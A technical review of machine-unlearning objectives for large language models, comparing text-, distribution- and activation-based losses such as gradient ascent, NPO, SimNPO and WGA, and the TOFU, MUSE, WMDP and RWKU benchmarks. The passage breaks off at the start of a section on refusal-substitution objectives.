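# Text-based, distribution-based and activation-based objectives for unlearning in large language models

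## What is an unlearning objective, and at which levels can it be defined?

Machine unlearning is extra training that removes chosen knowledge from a trained model and leaves the rest as it was. The usual motives for applying it to large language models are privacy and copyright. For example, a person may invoke the "right to be forgotten" in European data-protection law, or a publisher may find that a model reproduces its books. A newer motive is safety, since a model trained on virology papers and exploit code may help someone misuse them.

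The forget set contains the texts or questions whose knowledge the model should lose. The retain set contains texts or questions on which the model should behave as before. The original model is the model before unlearning, and many methods keep a frozen copy of it for comparison. Training needs a loss, a number that the optimiser makes smaller by adjusting the model's weights. Ordinary language-model training has one standard loss, next-token prediction, but unlearning has no standard loss. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers and describes objectives that differ in what they measure and where inside the model they measure it.

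### The model that never saw the data

The surest way to make a model forget a book is to delete the book from the training data and retrain from scratch. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this exact unlearning and uses it as the standard for methods that need less compute. On any text and by any measure, the unlearned model should score about the same as the retrained one. This standard is subtler than requiring the model never to produce the answer. A model that never read about an obscure novelist still writes fluent English and sometimes guesses the novelist's genre correctly. If an unlearned model gives the true answer almost no probability, it has gone too far, and that low probability can reveal that the training data once contained the text.

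Hardly anyone can retrain a large model on request, though. Retraining is expensive, and removal requests keep arriving. European rules allow thirty days for each, so if a second request arrives 31 days after the first, the developer has to finish the first removal and then start another on the resulting model. Outside auditors usually lack the training data. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, add that a model may learn a well-known fact from many scattered passages, and that nobody has a reliable way to find them all.

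Qiu and colleagues therefore adopt a looser goal, in which the model no longer memorises the forget set but retains everything else. This goal doesn't specify how the model should respond to questions about the forgotten material, and researchers use different losses depending on the response they want. Some accept any output that avoids the material, some want an explicit "I don't know", and others want the kind of wrong answer that a retrained model would give.

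### Forgetting and keeping in one formula

Most methods that retrain the weights fit a single template, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ drives the removal. The retain loss $\ell_r$ grows when the model's behaviour on the retain set deteriorates or drifts. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. At zero nothing protects the rest of the model, and at a very large value the model barely changes. Fan and colleagues searched values between 1 and 5 in their experiments. Too strong a forget loss causes over-forgetting, which is damage to the model's utility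 (its performance on everything it was supposed to keep).

Signs vary between papers, but the content of the objective is the same. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng et al., 2025) puts a minus sign in front of the forget term because it defines that term as the model's prediction error on the forget set, which unlearning should raise.

The forget and retain losses can be defined at different levels. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests a baseline that lowers the likelihood of the forget-set answers while keeping all of the model's next-token probabilities on the retain set close to those of the original model. A label such as "text-based" describes a method's forget loss.

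### Three places to attach a loss

Take the prompt "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is", about an invented author from the TOFU test. The model splits it into tokens and assigns each token a vector of numbers. Every layer then recomputes these vectors, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The vector that layer $\ell$ computes for a token is a hidden activation, $h^{(\ell)}$. After the last layer $L$, a matrix $W$ turns the activation of the final token into one raw score, a logit, for each entry $v$ in the vocabulary (leaving out a normalisation step):

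$$z = W h^{(L)}, \qquad p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The second formula, the softmax, converts logits into the output distribution, which gives each possible next token a probability. These probabilities add up to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the calculation.

Qiu and colleagues sort the losses used in fine-tuning by where along this path they act.

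A *text-based* objective trains the model to assign lower probabilities to the tokens of a written continuation, here "Historical Fiction". It may instead raise the probabilities of the tokens in a substitute, such as "I do not know the answer".

A *distribution-based* objective compares the entire vector $p$ with a target distribution $q$, which might spread probability evenly over the vocabulary or over plausible genres. The comparison most often uses the KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of how far one distribution is from another.

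An *activation-based* objective stops partway up, at some $h^{(\ell)}$, and compares that vector with a reference, for example a random direction.

The survey argues for distribution-based objectives because a single label per position restricts the optimisation, while a full distribution allows finer control. It argues for activation-based objectives on grounds of efficiency, since losses at the output treat the model as a black box and backpropagate through all of it. A loss at layer $\ell$ can change only the weights at or below that layer, so the layers above stay the same unless another loss term changes them.

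Whether that matters depends on where the model forms its answer. *TULIP* (2026) tested this with an "oracle", a stand-in for the ideal outcome of unlearning. For each forget-set prompt, it replaced the oracle's activation at one layer and at the final position with the activation from the model that still had the knowledge. The oracle then finished the calculation with its own upper layers and produced the forgotten token across the entire forget set. Those upper layers had therefore only read out an answer already present in the transplanted activation, and *TULIP* concludes that unlearning should disrupt the formation of the answer and leave the read-out alone.

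An output-level loss can fall because the lower layers stop forming the answer or because the upper layers stop passing it to the output, and the value of the loss does not distinguish the two. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods mostly have the second effect, suppressing the output while the hidden activations keep the knowledge. It also cautions that methods which edit activations do not guarantee full removal either. The choice of layer matters for activation-level objectives too. *Less is More* (2026) points out that late activations affect the token probabilities more immediately than early ones because they come directly before the output.

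### Where texts and distributions meet

The border between the first two levels is thinner than the names suggest. The KL divergence from a target $q$ to the model's distribution $p$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v)\log q(v) \;-\; \sum_v q(v)\log p(v).$$

The second part, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy. Now let $q$ be "one-hot": probability 1 on a single token $y$ and 0 on all others. The first sum vanishes (with the usual convention $0 \log 0 = 0$), and of the second only one term survives, which leaves

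$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\log p(y).$$

That is exactly the loss of ordinary next-token training. If the model gives "Historical" a probability of 0.8, both quantities equal $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$. Training a model to answer "I do not know" is therefore already distribution matching, with a target that puts all its weight on one token at each step. And if the trainer draws many different substitute answers at random, the average loss equals the cross-entropy to the distribution they came from, so a large enough stock of texts does the work of a soft target, only more noisily. (The identity needs the target in first place. With the two distributions swapped, the divergence from a one-hot target is infinite as soon as the model gives any other token a chance.)

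The levels differ in how much the loss specifies. Suppose training lowers the probability of the token "Historical" from 0.8 to 0.01. A loss that depends only on that token's probability has the same value whether the freed 0.79 goes to "Romance" and other genres or to a meaningless string of characters. A full target distribution specifies where that probability should go.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), one of the most widely used methods, looks at first like a hybrid, because its formula contains the frozen original model. The original enters only through the ratio

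$$\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(x)},$$

where $x$ is a text from the forget set. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum over the tokens of $x$, and for each of them the original model contributes a single number, the probability of the token that the text contains. Two models that agree on those numbers and differ on the whole remaining vocabulary have the same NPO loss. NPO consults the original model about how far it has already moved on the given text, which makes it text-based with a brake.

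### A rival classification

Fan and colleagues instead sort twelve methods by how they change the model relative to the original. *Divergence-driven* methods push the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original. *Representation misalignment* does the same to hidden activations. *Rejection-based* methods train the model towards an explicit refusal, so they specify a target response, while the other two families mostly specify only what to move away from. The table places eleven methods in both schemes. An asterisk marks a placement that follows from a scheme's definitions but that its creators do not list.

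| Method | What its forget loss does | Level | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (GA) | lowers the likelihood of forget texts | text | divergence-driven |
| NPO | lowers it, with a brake tied to the original model | text | divergence-driven |
| SimNPO | lowers it, adjusting for text length, without the original model | text | divergence-driven |
| IDK ("I don't know") | raises the likelihood of a refusal | text | rejection-based |
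| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | favours a refusal over the true answer | text* | rejection-based |
| Who's Harry Potter (WHP) | matches generic predictions built by swapping names | distribution | no clear match |
| RKLD | matches the original's predictions after lowering suspect logits | distribution | no clear match |
| Erasing via language modeling (ELM) | matches the original's predictions under a "novice" prompt | distribution* | rejection-based |
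| Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) | steers activations to a random vector | activation | representation misalignment |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | turns activations away from the original's | activation* | representation misalignment |
| LUNAR | steers activations into a region that yields refusals | activation | rejection-based* |

LUNAR is the clearest example that the schemes classify objectives by different criteria. The level is where the loss is defined and the family is the outcome intended for the model, so an objective at any level can aim for refusal. The term "divergence-driven" also describes an effect more than a formula, since gradient ascent and SimNPO include no comparison with the original model, although both move the model away from it.

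The mismatch limits what can be learned from Fan and colleagues' comparison of twelve methods. Only one of them, ELM, counts as distribution-based, so the results are much more useful for comparing text-based and activation-based objectives than for comparing either with distribution-based ones. Other surveys group methods by how they are implemented. Li and colleagues, for example, put RMU under "localized parameter modification" because it updates only a few layers, and RKLD under methods that need an auxiliary model.

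### Test beds and scores

Four benchmarks supply most of the numbers in this field, and they differ in what they count as success.

TOFU contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, all written by GPT-4. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because information about these authors exists only in TOFU, a second model fine-tuned on just the remaining authors closely approximates a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten ones, and takes less compute to produce.

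The benchmark's main measure of forgetting starts from the *truth ratio*,

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|} \text{ over five wrong answers } \hat a}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer to question $q$ and the exponents correct for length. The paraphrase matters, because a model may lose the exact wording it learned and still favour the right fact. *Forget quality* is then the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the spread of truth ratios in the unlearned model with the spread in the reference model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) counts anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. The threshold deserves some caution: a high p-value means that the test found no difference, and with two authors it has only 40 questions to find one in, against 400 with twenty.

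*Model utility* in TOFU is the harmonic mean of nine scores, three each on the retained authors, real authors and world facts, so one score near zero makes the overall figure low. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of forget quality and utility, so runs that forget by damaging the model score poorly.

**MUSE** uses real text, with one half built from BBC news articles and the other from the Harry Potter novels. The retain set for the novels consists of fan-wiki pages about them. MUSE scores verbatim memory by giving the model the opening of a passage and comparing its continuation with the real one, and it scores knowledge by comparing the model's answers with the true answers. Both comparisons use ROUGE, here based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order. A third score, PrivLeak, is based on a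 test of whether an outsider could tell from the model's loss that it was trained on the forget set. The score is the relative difference between how well this test works on the unlearned model and on the retrained model. It should be near zero, and both too little forgetting and too much count as leaks.

In both TOFU and MUSE, the model is first trained on the material it will later unlearn. Fan and colleagues found that this training alone made the model substantially worse at following instructions. The baseline for utility scores on both benchmarks is therefore a model that is already worse than the one its developer released.

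**WMDP** does not first teach the model the material to be unlearned. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, covering knowledge that is close to dangerous capabilities but not dangerous to publish. The conference version has 3,668 questions, and an earlier version had 4,157. Blind guessing scores 25%, and an unlearned model should score near that while keeping its score on general tests. There is no retrained model to compare it with. A low score suggests that the model lacks knowledge a malicious user would need, but a high score does not prove that it could help build a weapon.

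**RWKU** asks models to forget 200 real celebrities. It supplies no forget or retain texts for training, but suggests having the original model generate them. It has 13,131 questions about the targets, more than half of them phrased to trick the model into revealing knowledge it should have forgotten, and 11,379 about neighbouring facts it should retain. Later work has relaxed this setup. For example, *RepSelect* (2026) unlearns ten celebrities jointly from 801 passages about them and uses passages about the next ten as its retain set.

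WMDP's multiple-choice format is easy to score, and a model cannot avoid the question by writing about something else. But models in very different states can choose the same wrong letter. In tests by Fan and colleagues, NPO and RMU both brought accuracy on WMDP close to chance, at 28% and 27%. Fan and colleagues also had the models write free-form answers, and used a separate language model to judge whether each answer implied the correct one. They call the share of answers that pass the entailment score (ES). Qiu and colleagues use the same abbreviation for extraction strength, a measure of memorised text. The original model had an entailment score of 70%, the RMU model 16% and the NPO model 2%. On one sample question, both unlearned models picked the same wrong option. In free text, the RMU model wrote an irrelevant but recognisable sentence, and the NPO model repeated a username-like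 fragment over and over. An entailment score as low as NPO's can therefore reflect broken prose as well as lost knowledge, so it needs to be read alongside a test of ordinary writing ability.

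## What happens when a model is trained to make a text less likely?

Ordinary language-model training raises the probability of each token in a text, given the tokens before it. The oldest approach to unlearning reverses this training to lower those probabilities. Most later text-based objectives are attempts to fix this approach, and they differ mainly in how strongly they keep lowering a token's probability once the model has largely forgotten it.

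### Gradient ascent

For a forget-set question $x$ with answer $y$, ordinary training minimises the prediction loss $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Gradient ascent (GA) climbs that loss instead, which is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so gradient ascent raises that loss to try to undo the training. The loss has no upper limit, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. A model that already gives the text a probability of one in a million can still raise the loss by lowering that probability to one in a billion.

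The gradient gives no reason to stop either. Take an answer of a single token $y$ with logit $z_y$ and probability $p$. Because $\log p = z_y - \log\sum_u e^{z_u}$,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}}{\partial z_v} = -p_v \quad (v \neq y).$$

A descent step on this loss pushes the target token's logit down in proportion to $1-p$. It pushes every other token's logit up in proportion to that token's probability, which affects where the removed probability goes. Ordinary training pushes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the push shrinks toward zero as the model learns the token and $p$ approaches 1. Under gradient ascent, the push grows as the model forgets. If the original model gives the token a probability of 0.8, the push starts at 0.2, then rises to 0.92 when $p$ is 0.08 and 0.992 when $p$ is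 0.008, close to its maximum of 1.

It never exceeds 1, so the damage comes from many steps adding up. *Negative Preference Optimization* proves this for logistic regression with nearly orthogonal inputs, where ascent moves the weights away from their starting point at a constant rate throughout training. In a language model, the same weights also produce every other text, so ascent quickly damages those too. On TOFU, with the chat version of Llama-2-7B, utility soon dropped to zero and the model wrote gibberish. Forget quality rose briefly and then collapsed too, because a model that writes gibberish doesn't resemble one that never read about the authors it was meant to forget. With two authors to forget, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes ascent as a method for small forget sets and a few epochs (passes through the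 data).

Most uses of ascent add some protection. GradDiff, short for gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GradDiff}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The second term cannot fall below zero, but the first can fall forever. The sum therefore has no minimum for any value of $\lambda$, as long as the model can keep making the forget texts less likely while its loss on the retain texts stays bounded. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, compared gradient ascent alone with GradDiff on the ten-author version of TOFU. Ascent alone ended with a utility of 0 and GradDiff with 0.56, against 0.62 for the original model. Forget quality was around $10^{-9}$ for both. The retain term preserved most of the model's utility but did not make the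 model resemble the retrained one.

### A brake tied to the original model

NPO comes from preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats the forget-set answer as a rejected answer and does without a preferred one. With $p$ now the probability of the whole answer and $p_0$ the value the original model gives it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad \beta > 0.$$

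This loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of ascent multiplied, for each example, by a weight:

$$w_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_0^{\beta}}.$$

At the start $p = p_0$ and the weight is 1. As the answer becomes less likely than it was, the weight shrinks towards zero. For the one-token answer with $p_0 = 0.8$ the numbers are:

| Current $p$ | Ascent push, $1-p$ | NPO weight, $\beta = 1$ | Resulting push | NPO weight, $\beta = 0.1$ | Resulting push |
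|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 0.008 | 0.992 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

With $\beta = 1$ the push has nearly gone after a hundredfold drop. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is still almost four times as strong as at the start. As $\beta$ goes to 0, both $p^\beta$ and $p_0^\beta$ go to 1, so the weight becomes 1 at every $p$ and NPO turns into gradient ascent. (The loss itself grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks, but only through the constant $\tfrac{2}{\beta}\log 2$, which has no gradient.)

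The right $\beta$ depends on the length of the texts, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token of a 40-token answer falls to half its former probability, the whole answer becomes about a trillion times less likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is then 0.12, although the same setting has little effect on a single token. At $\beta = 1$, the weight for a 40-token answer falls much earlier, and a drop of only 10% per token already cuts it to 0.03.

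In the logistic-regression setting where gradient ascent moves away from the original weights at a constant rate, *Negative Preference Optimization* proves that the distance under NPO grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. NPO therefore also drifts without limit, but exponentially more slowly. On TOFU, its forget quality rose and then stayed level for several epochs. With 20 authors to forget, NPO plus a retain loss was the only method tested that both reached a forget quality above 0.05 and kept most of the model's utility. With a heavier retain loss, it exceeded 0.05 even when the forget set made up 90% of the data.

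*TULIP* reports less favourable later results on Llama-3.1-8B. When the model has to forget two authors, forget quality is 0.70 with GradDiff, 0.81 with NPO and 0.84 with SimNPO, the variant described next. For ten authors the scores are 0.00, 0.24 and 0.04, and for twenty all three are 0.00. The paper uses these methods as baselines for a rival method it proposes, and the results depend heavily on tuning. Still, the brake has not made forgetting reliable on large forget sets.

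### Measuring against zero instead of the original

Fan, Liu and colleagues object to how NPO uses the original model. The weight depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen relative to the original model, regardless of where it started. Suppose the original model gives a one-token answer a probability of only 0.01, so there is little left to forget. NPO still begins with a weight of 1 and, at $\beta = 1$, reduces it to 0.18 only when the probability has dropped to 0.001. Every example also starts with the same weight, so NPO behaves like plain ascent in the first epoch. In their TOFU runs, NPO lost more utility than their alternative during that epoch.

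This alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimNPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \bar p^{\,\beta}\right)\right], \qquad \bar p = p_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

(The full version has an additional margin parameter, which is normally zero.) The quantity $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long answer no longer looks improbable merely because it is long. The weight on the ascent gradient becomes

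$$w_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = \frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1 + \bar p^{\,\beta}} \cdot \frac{1}{|y|}.$$

For the one-token answer that starts at probability 0.01, this weight is 0.02 from the first step. For the 40-token answer whose tokens have each lost 10% of their probability, the weight falls by about 5% if the tokens started near certainty, while NPO's weight falls by 97%. As $\beta$ goes to 0, the weight tends to $1/|y|$, and SimNPO becomes gradient ascent in which longer answers count for less.

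To support this treatment of length, Fan, Liu and colleagues report that NPO's forget quality on TOFU was 0.81 on the longer half of the forget set and 0.58 on the shorter half. They also trained a small GPT-2 model on artificial sequences that move randomly among a few states, some for 20 steps and others for 5. When both methods forgot the short sequences equally well, NPO changed the model's predictions on the retained sequences more than SimNPO did.

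A similar but weaker argument is that NPO pushes less on strongly memorised answers because a large $p_0$ makes the weight smaller. That holds only if $p$ stays fixed while $p_0$ varies. The weight depends on the ratio of the two, which is 1 for every answer at the first step, so every answer starts with the same weight. Even so, NPO's forget quality was close to zero on the strongly memorised part of the forget set, which is the observation the argument was meant to explain.

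In the SimNPO paper's main comparison, on ten TOFU authors, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 and NPO reached 0.79, with utilities of 0.58 and 0.57 respectively. The difference was larger on the Harry Potter half of MUSE, where the knowledge score on the retain set was 48 for SimNPO, 24 for NPO and 67 for the original model. *TULIP*'s results do not settle which method is better, because at ten authors NPO is ahead on Llama-3.1-8B and SimNPO is ahead on the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2.

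Training without the original model may also save time. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed training runs on that small Llama. NPO took 20.5 minutes and GradDiff took 10.5. NPO may be slower because each step needs an extra pass through the frozen original.

### Which steps and layers do the damage?

Final scores don't show when a run went wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, therefore compare gradients during training. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a measure of how badly the model performs on some dataset $D$, by default its prediction loss. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on the unlearning loss $\mathcal{L}_u$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_u$. To first order, $\mathcal{R}$ then changes by $-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{R}^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_u$. The dot product is the gradient effect, or G-effect, at step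 $t$:

$$e^{(t)} = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{R}(D;\theta^{(t)})^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u(D_f;\theta^{(t)}).$$

A negative value means the step makes performance on $D$ worse. A good objective has a strongly negative G-effect when $D$ is the forget set and a G-effect of zero or more when $D$ is the retained data. The dot product is a sum over weights, so it can also be calculated separately for each layer.

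Wang and colleagues computed the G-effect for Llama-2-7B on ten TOFU authors, over five epochs or about 60 steps. For gradient ascent, the G-effect on the forget set went from about 0 to $-3.5 \times 10^5$. It is negative by construction, because with prediction loss as the measure, $\mathcal{R}$ on the forget set is $-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}$, and the dot product is minus the squared length of the gradient. The G-effect on the retained data, which measures the harm to the rest of the model's performance, followed the same curve at a similar or larger size. Most of the damage occurred between steps 20 and 40. Before step 20, the forgetting could still outweigh the harm. After step 40, both values were near zero, but the effects of the steps add up, so the earlier damage remained and little was added to it.

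The G-effect was also far larger in the bottom third of the network than in the middle or top thirds, and it was very small for the input embeddings. It was large and did not die away in the final matrix, which produces the logits. Wang and colleagues suggest that training was rescaling the logits to lower a loss that has no lower bound. They interpret the result for the bottom layers as damage to general knowledge stored there, but a large gradient shows that the loss is sensitive to those weights and is weak evidence of what they store. The magnitudes are also less trustworthy than the signs and the timing, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and leaves out curvature, which Wang and colleagues list as a drawback. Their default set-up instead clips large gradients and uses AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the update for each weight.

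They explain the collapse by writing the gradient of ascent as a sum over tokens of $\frac{1}{p_i}\nabla p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token. The factor $1/p_i$, which they call inverse confidence, passed $10^{17}$ around step 30. However, $\nabla p_i$ contains a factor $p_i$ that cancels it, so the gradient with respect to the token's logit stays below 1 in magnitude. They are still right that training keeps acting at nearly full strength on tokens whose probability it has already driven close to zero.

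Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) corrects this token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WGA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\sum_i p_i^{\alpha} \log p_i\right].$$

The optimiser treats $p_i^\alpha$ as a fixed weight when it computes the gradient. If the gradient also passed through the weight, training would raise a token's probability once it fell below $e^{-1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$ the method is ordinary ascent. With $\alpha = 1$ the weight exactly cancels the inverse confidence, and the push in the one-token example falls from 0.16 at $p = 0.8$ to 0.07 and then 0.008. Even $\alpha = 0.1$ made the G-effect on the forget set outweigh the damage to retained data, so Wang and colleagues prefer small values. But their tuned settings for the TOFU benchmark are 5 and 7. These nearly eliminate the push once a token's probability drops below one half, so the gradient analysis evidently doesn't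 predict the best setting.

NPO's G-effects were much smaller than those of ascent and settled sooner, and both differences grew with $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ or 2, the damage to retained data was smaller than the effect on the forget set. The final matrix, which was prominent under ascent, hardly mattered under NPO. To test whether NPO's weight does more than stop training early, Wang and colleagues compared each example's weight with the harm that ascent on that example would do. Large weights went mostly to examples whose removal did little harm, but these examples often contributed less to forgetting as well. At $\beta = 1$, the weighting was also plainly wrong for some of the most harmful examples, which received weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

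One weight for a whole answer is crude in any case. If a single token in an answer has become a million times less likely, NPO at $\beta = 1$ stops pushing on all the others. Token-wise NPO (TNPO) gives each token its own weight,

$$w_i = \frac{2p_i^{\beta}}{p_i^{\beta} + p_{0,i}^{\beta}},$$

where $p_{0,i}$ is the original model's probability for that token. On a one-token answer it is identical to NPO. On longer ones it needs a larger $\beta$, because the ratio for one token moves much less than the product of forty. The tuned settings fit this: 0.5 for NPO, and 4 or 5 for TNPO. TNPO's G-effect was strongly negative on the forget set and close to zero on retained data. On TOFU, WGA and TNPO mostly removed more than NPO and kept more of the rest, with a retain term added to every method. WGA is the default that Wang and colleagues recommend, because it has only one setting to tune. None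 of the forget losses kept the G-effect on retained data from going negative, though, so none of them makes a retain term unnecessary.

### The price of a push that fades

A forget loss whose gradient shrinks as the text becomes less likely can also stop lowering the text's probability too soon. When it is combined with a retain loss, training settles where the two gradients balance. If the forget gradient is already close to zero, a small opposing gradient from retain texts with similar wording is enough to keep the forgotten token's probability from falling further.

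*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 unlearning methods on TOFU, at three sizes of Llama 3, with a reference model trained only on the retained authors. The comparison used the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of the most likely alternative, at the position in each forget-set answer where the model was least certain. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the unlearned model had a higher margin than the reference, so it favoured the correct token more than a model that had never seen the answer. The exception was GradDiff on the 8-billion-parameter model, where the model had lost its general utility. Plain gradient ascent, which the paper treated separately, drove the margin down without limit and ruined the model within tens of steps.

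NPO and its relatives stop above the reference because their weight shrinks roughly as $p^\beta$. This cannot be the only cause, because GradDiff also stopped above the reference at the two smaller sizes, and its push does not fade. For such methods, Yin and colleagues assume, but do not derive, that the retain loss keeps the token's probability up.

### Can ascent forget at all?

All these repairs are based on the assumption that lowering the likelihood of forget texts is the right approach and that the difficulty is knowing when to stop. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) dispute that approach in *Ascent Fails to Forget*. They use the retrained model as their standard and argue that ascent ignores how much the forget and retain sets have in common.

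Their starting point is a forget set drawn at random from the training data. To a model retrained without them, these examples are simply unseen data from a familiar source. Its accuracy on them, $\mathrm{Acc}_F$, should therefore match its accuracy on a test set, $\mathrm{Acc}_T$:

$$P\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_T - \mathrm{Acc}_F| \geq \epsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}.$$

For 400 examples, the chance of a gap of ten percentage points or more is below 0.1%. If the retrained model does well on test data, a method that forces errors on the forget set makes the model less like the retrained one.

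A second argument uses logistic regression. Suppose all training examples are copies of one another, and the request is to forget some of the copies. Retraining on the rest changes nothing, because the average loss is the same as before. But when ascent on the forgotten copies is combined with descent on the others, the two average losses cancel exactly, leaving only the regularisation term, which pulls the weight to zero. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove more generally that, for a range of forget-set sizes, the original model lies between the retrained solution and the one that ascent and descent approach. In that range even the first step moves away from the retrained solution, so stopping early cannot help. They also construct a four-point classification problem in which ascent leaves the model in a poor local minimum that later fine-tuning on the retain set cannot escape.

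Their main experiments use ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs. They compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones, over many settings and several forget sets. Most runs either barely changed the original model or broke it. For the images with the most influence on the classifier's predictions, no run showed any sign of unlearning. For ten random images, some runs seemed to succeed, but only if one chose the learning rate and stopping point after seeing the score. They call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion".

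The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a proof by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues that gradient ascent "systematically fails to achieve forgetting in overparameterized networks" and applies it to language models. However, their theorems cover only logistic regression under restrictive assumptions about the data, and they acknowledge the simplicity of this setting as a limitation.

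The argument about direction depends on how well a retrained model would do on the forget set, which differs between photographs and facts. A classifier that has never seen a particular photograph of a cat usually still recognises the cat, because it has learned from thousands of other photographs. But a language model cannot infer an invented author's birthplace from the biographies of 180 other invented authors. In the TOFU experiments of Fan, Liu and colleagues, the original model gave the forget-set answers a length-adjusted probability of 0.99, and the retrained model gave them 0.15. Lowering the likelihood is therefore the right direction until it falls below the retrained model's. Consistent with this, forget quality under ascent rises before it collapses. GradDiff's score of 0.70 for two authors in *TULIP* would also be surprising if the method went wrong from the first step, although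 a test of 40 questions is lenient.

The argument is stronger for individual tokens. *TULIP* also found that a model that had never seen the forget set correctly predicted the next token in that set's answers 61% of the time. The tokens it predicted correctly are mostly ordinary language, and gradient ascent on them pushes the original model away from the retrained one. Yin and colleagues found that about 44% of the two-word sequences in TOFU's forget set also occur in its retain set. How entangled the two sets are depends on the model as well as the data. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compared networks before and after "grokking", a late jump in generalisation long after a network has fitted its training data. The correlation between forget and retain gradients was at least 0.99 before the jump and between 0.43 and 0.52 after it. At 0.99, almost any step that raises the loss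 on one set also raises it on the other.

The warning about choosing the stopping point afterwards applies almost unchanged to language models. Yang and colleagues followed unlearning runs on TOFU and found that the training loss moved steadily in one direction while the balance of forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse, so the loss can't be used to decide when to stop. They also found that GradDiff, NPO and WGA were all sensitive to their settings, and that settings tuned for one model or dataset often failed on another. A good score for any of these methods may be due in large part to tuning on the benchmark itself. Someone handling a real removal request usually has no retrained model to tune against.

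The token-level weights don't remove the overlap problem either. WGA gives its largest weights to the tokens the model assigns the highest probability, and these include common words like "the" and "of", which the model would learn from any English text. TNPO starts with a weight of 1 on every token. Neither weight depends on whether the token is also likely under the retained data, so only the retain term can restore the ordinary language that the forget loss makes less likely.

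## What happens when a model is trained to give a different answer?

Substitution objectives pair each forget-set question with a new answer, either a refusal or an invented fact, and train the model to give that answer instead. A developer can therefore read the intended output before training starts. Gradient ascent and similar methods lower the probability of the true answer without specifying what the model should write in its place.

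### Refusals and invented facts

The simplest version is a TOFU baseline, which swaps the true answers for variants of "I don't know" (IDK). If $D_{\mathrm{IDK}}$ is the stock of refusals, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IDK}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\; r\in D_{\mathrm{IDK}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x)\big].$$

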